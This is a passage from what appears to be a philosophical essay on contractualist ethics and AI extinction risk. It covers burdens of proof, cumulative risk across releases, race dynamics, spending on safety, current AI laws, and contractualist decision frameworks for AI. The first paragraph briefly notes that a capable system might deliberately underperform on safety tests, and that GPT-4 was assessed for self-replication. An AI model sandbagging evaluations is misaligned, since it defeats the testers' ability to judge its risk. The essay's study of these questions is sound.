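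Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before releasing a system, that its risk is small. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also places the burden of proof on those who want to build artificial general intelligence, because intelligence may not help a species survive in the long run. This fits contractualism well, since the company owes the justification and knows most about its own system. But Häggström doubts that current safety tests could meet the burden. Testers cannot try every situation a system will meet in use, and a capable system might deliberately do badly on the tests. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the system was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and called for more research.

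A limit on risk also has to cover more than one release. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term *Faust parameter*, the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. Aaronson's own figure is 2%. If each new system carried a 2% risk, the chance humanity survived 35 of them would be 0.98^35, about 49%. Every step would pass Frick's decomposition test if each release offered each person benefits worth a 2% risk of death, so the test would not limit the total risk.

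### When rivals would build it anyway

A developer may say that holding back is pointless because its competitors will go ahead. Suppose a rival is certain to launch a system with a 20% risk, and the company could launch first with a 15% risk. Nora's expected remaining life would be 0.85 × 60 = 51 years instead of 48, and everybody else would also do better. If those are really the only options, nobody has a complaint against the company.

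Contractualists usually judge a principle by supposing that everyone follows it. If a principle let a company launch an AI system whenever it believed that others would launch something worse, companies that followed it would race one another, and Shulman and Thornley warn that racing leads developers to cut corners. If a race raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, a newborn could reject this principle in favour of one that requires all the companies to hold back together. A company cannot answer her by pointing to its rivals, because they are relying on the same excuse.

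The harder case is a company whose rivals would ignore any such principle, though it can still try to change what they do. The online post *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* notes that many arguments end with the claim that coordination is infeasible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how countries could carry out a halt, aiming to stop before AI systems can automate AI research. Bostrom warns that such agreements may fail. Some parties might cheat, work might move to military programmes or less careful countries, and enforcement might require oppressive controls. If he is right, the newborn's prospects under a failed agreement could be worse than under a careful launch, which would weaken her complaint.

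The excuse also requires evidence that the company's own system is safer. The company is badly placed to judge this because its founders may gain wealth and fame that other people will not. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors should be willing to take larger gambles than would be rational for humanity, even if they value their own survival.

### What the law asks of developers

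For a danger of this size, the Hand formula would require great precaution. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the premise that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's national income per head. He argues that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of national income a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the money reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. As with Shulman and Thornley's programme, an ex ante contractualist can agree if people pay roughly in proportion to what they gain.

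Legislators have asked for much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a system could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. But it sets no maximum probability for such an event and lets developers choose their own thresholds. An earlier California bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it also sets no limit on the remaining risk. So a developer can comply with these laws without being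 able to justify the remaining risk to Nora.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that governments have a duty under international law to regulate AI even though the evidence of danger is inconclusive. It relies on the precautionary principle, which the European Commission has said "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". It also cites a European court ruling that public health, safety and the environment take precedence over economic interests. That priority would help Nora against a company that wanted only profits, but it does not settle her dispute with Walter, because he also has an interest in his health.

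### AI systems that reason like contractualists

Some researchers want AI systems themselves to reason as contractualists. The most detailed proposal is *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026). In its main example, a household assistant knows that one person has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell that person's partner. The smoker's privacy objection has a weight of 3 and the partner's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2, so the assistant keeps quiet. The system compares single reasons and never adds them up. It also treats the facts as settled and doesn't use probabilities, so the smoker's objection would still have a weight of 3 if there were only a 10% chance that telling the partner would expose anything private.

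Multiplying each weight by a probability would turn this into an ex ante test, but the weights only rank objections from weaker to stronger, so we cannot say whether half of a 3 is more or less than a 2. The designers would first need a scale on which the distances between weights are meaningful. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, propose choosing principles for AI through impartial deliberation, so the treatment of uncertain harms would depend on the principles chosen.

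*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) proposes a way for AI systems that must obey absolute prohibitions to handle risk. The system calculates how seriously an act can be expected to break a duty, then rounds the result. The tiny risk of killing someone on a drive to the supermarket rounds to zero, so the system may drive. The same tiny chance of killing a billion people does not, because the system rounds the expected harm rather than the probability. The rounding becomes stricter as the system takes more risks, so that it cannot split one forbidden act into many permitted ones. But the system adds up deaths, so a contractualist could not adopt it without giving up pairwise comparison.
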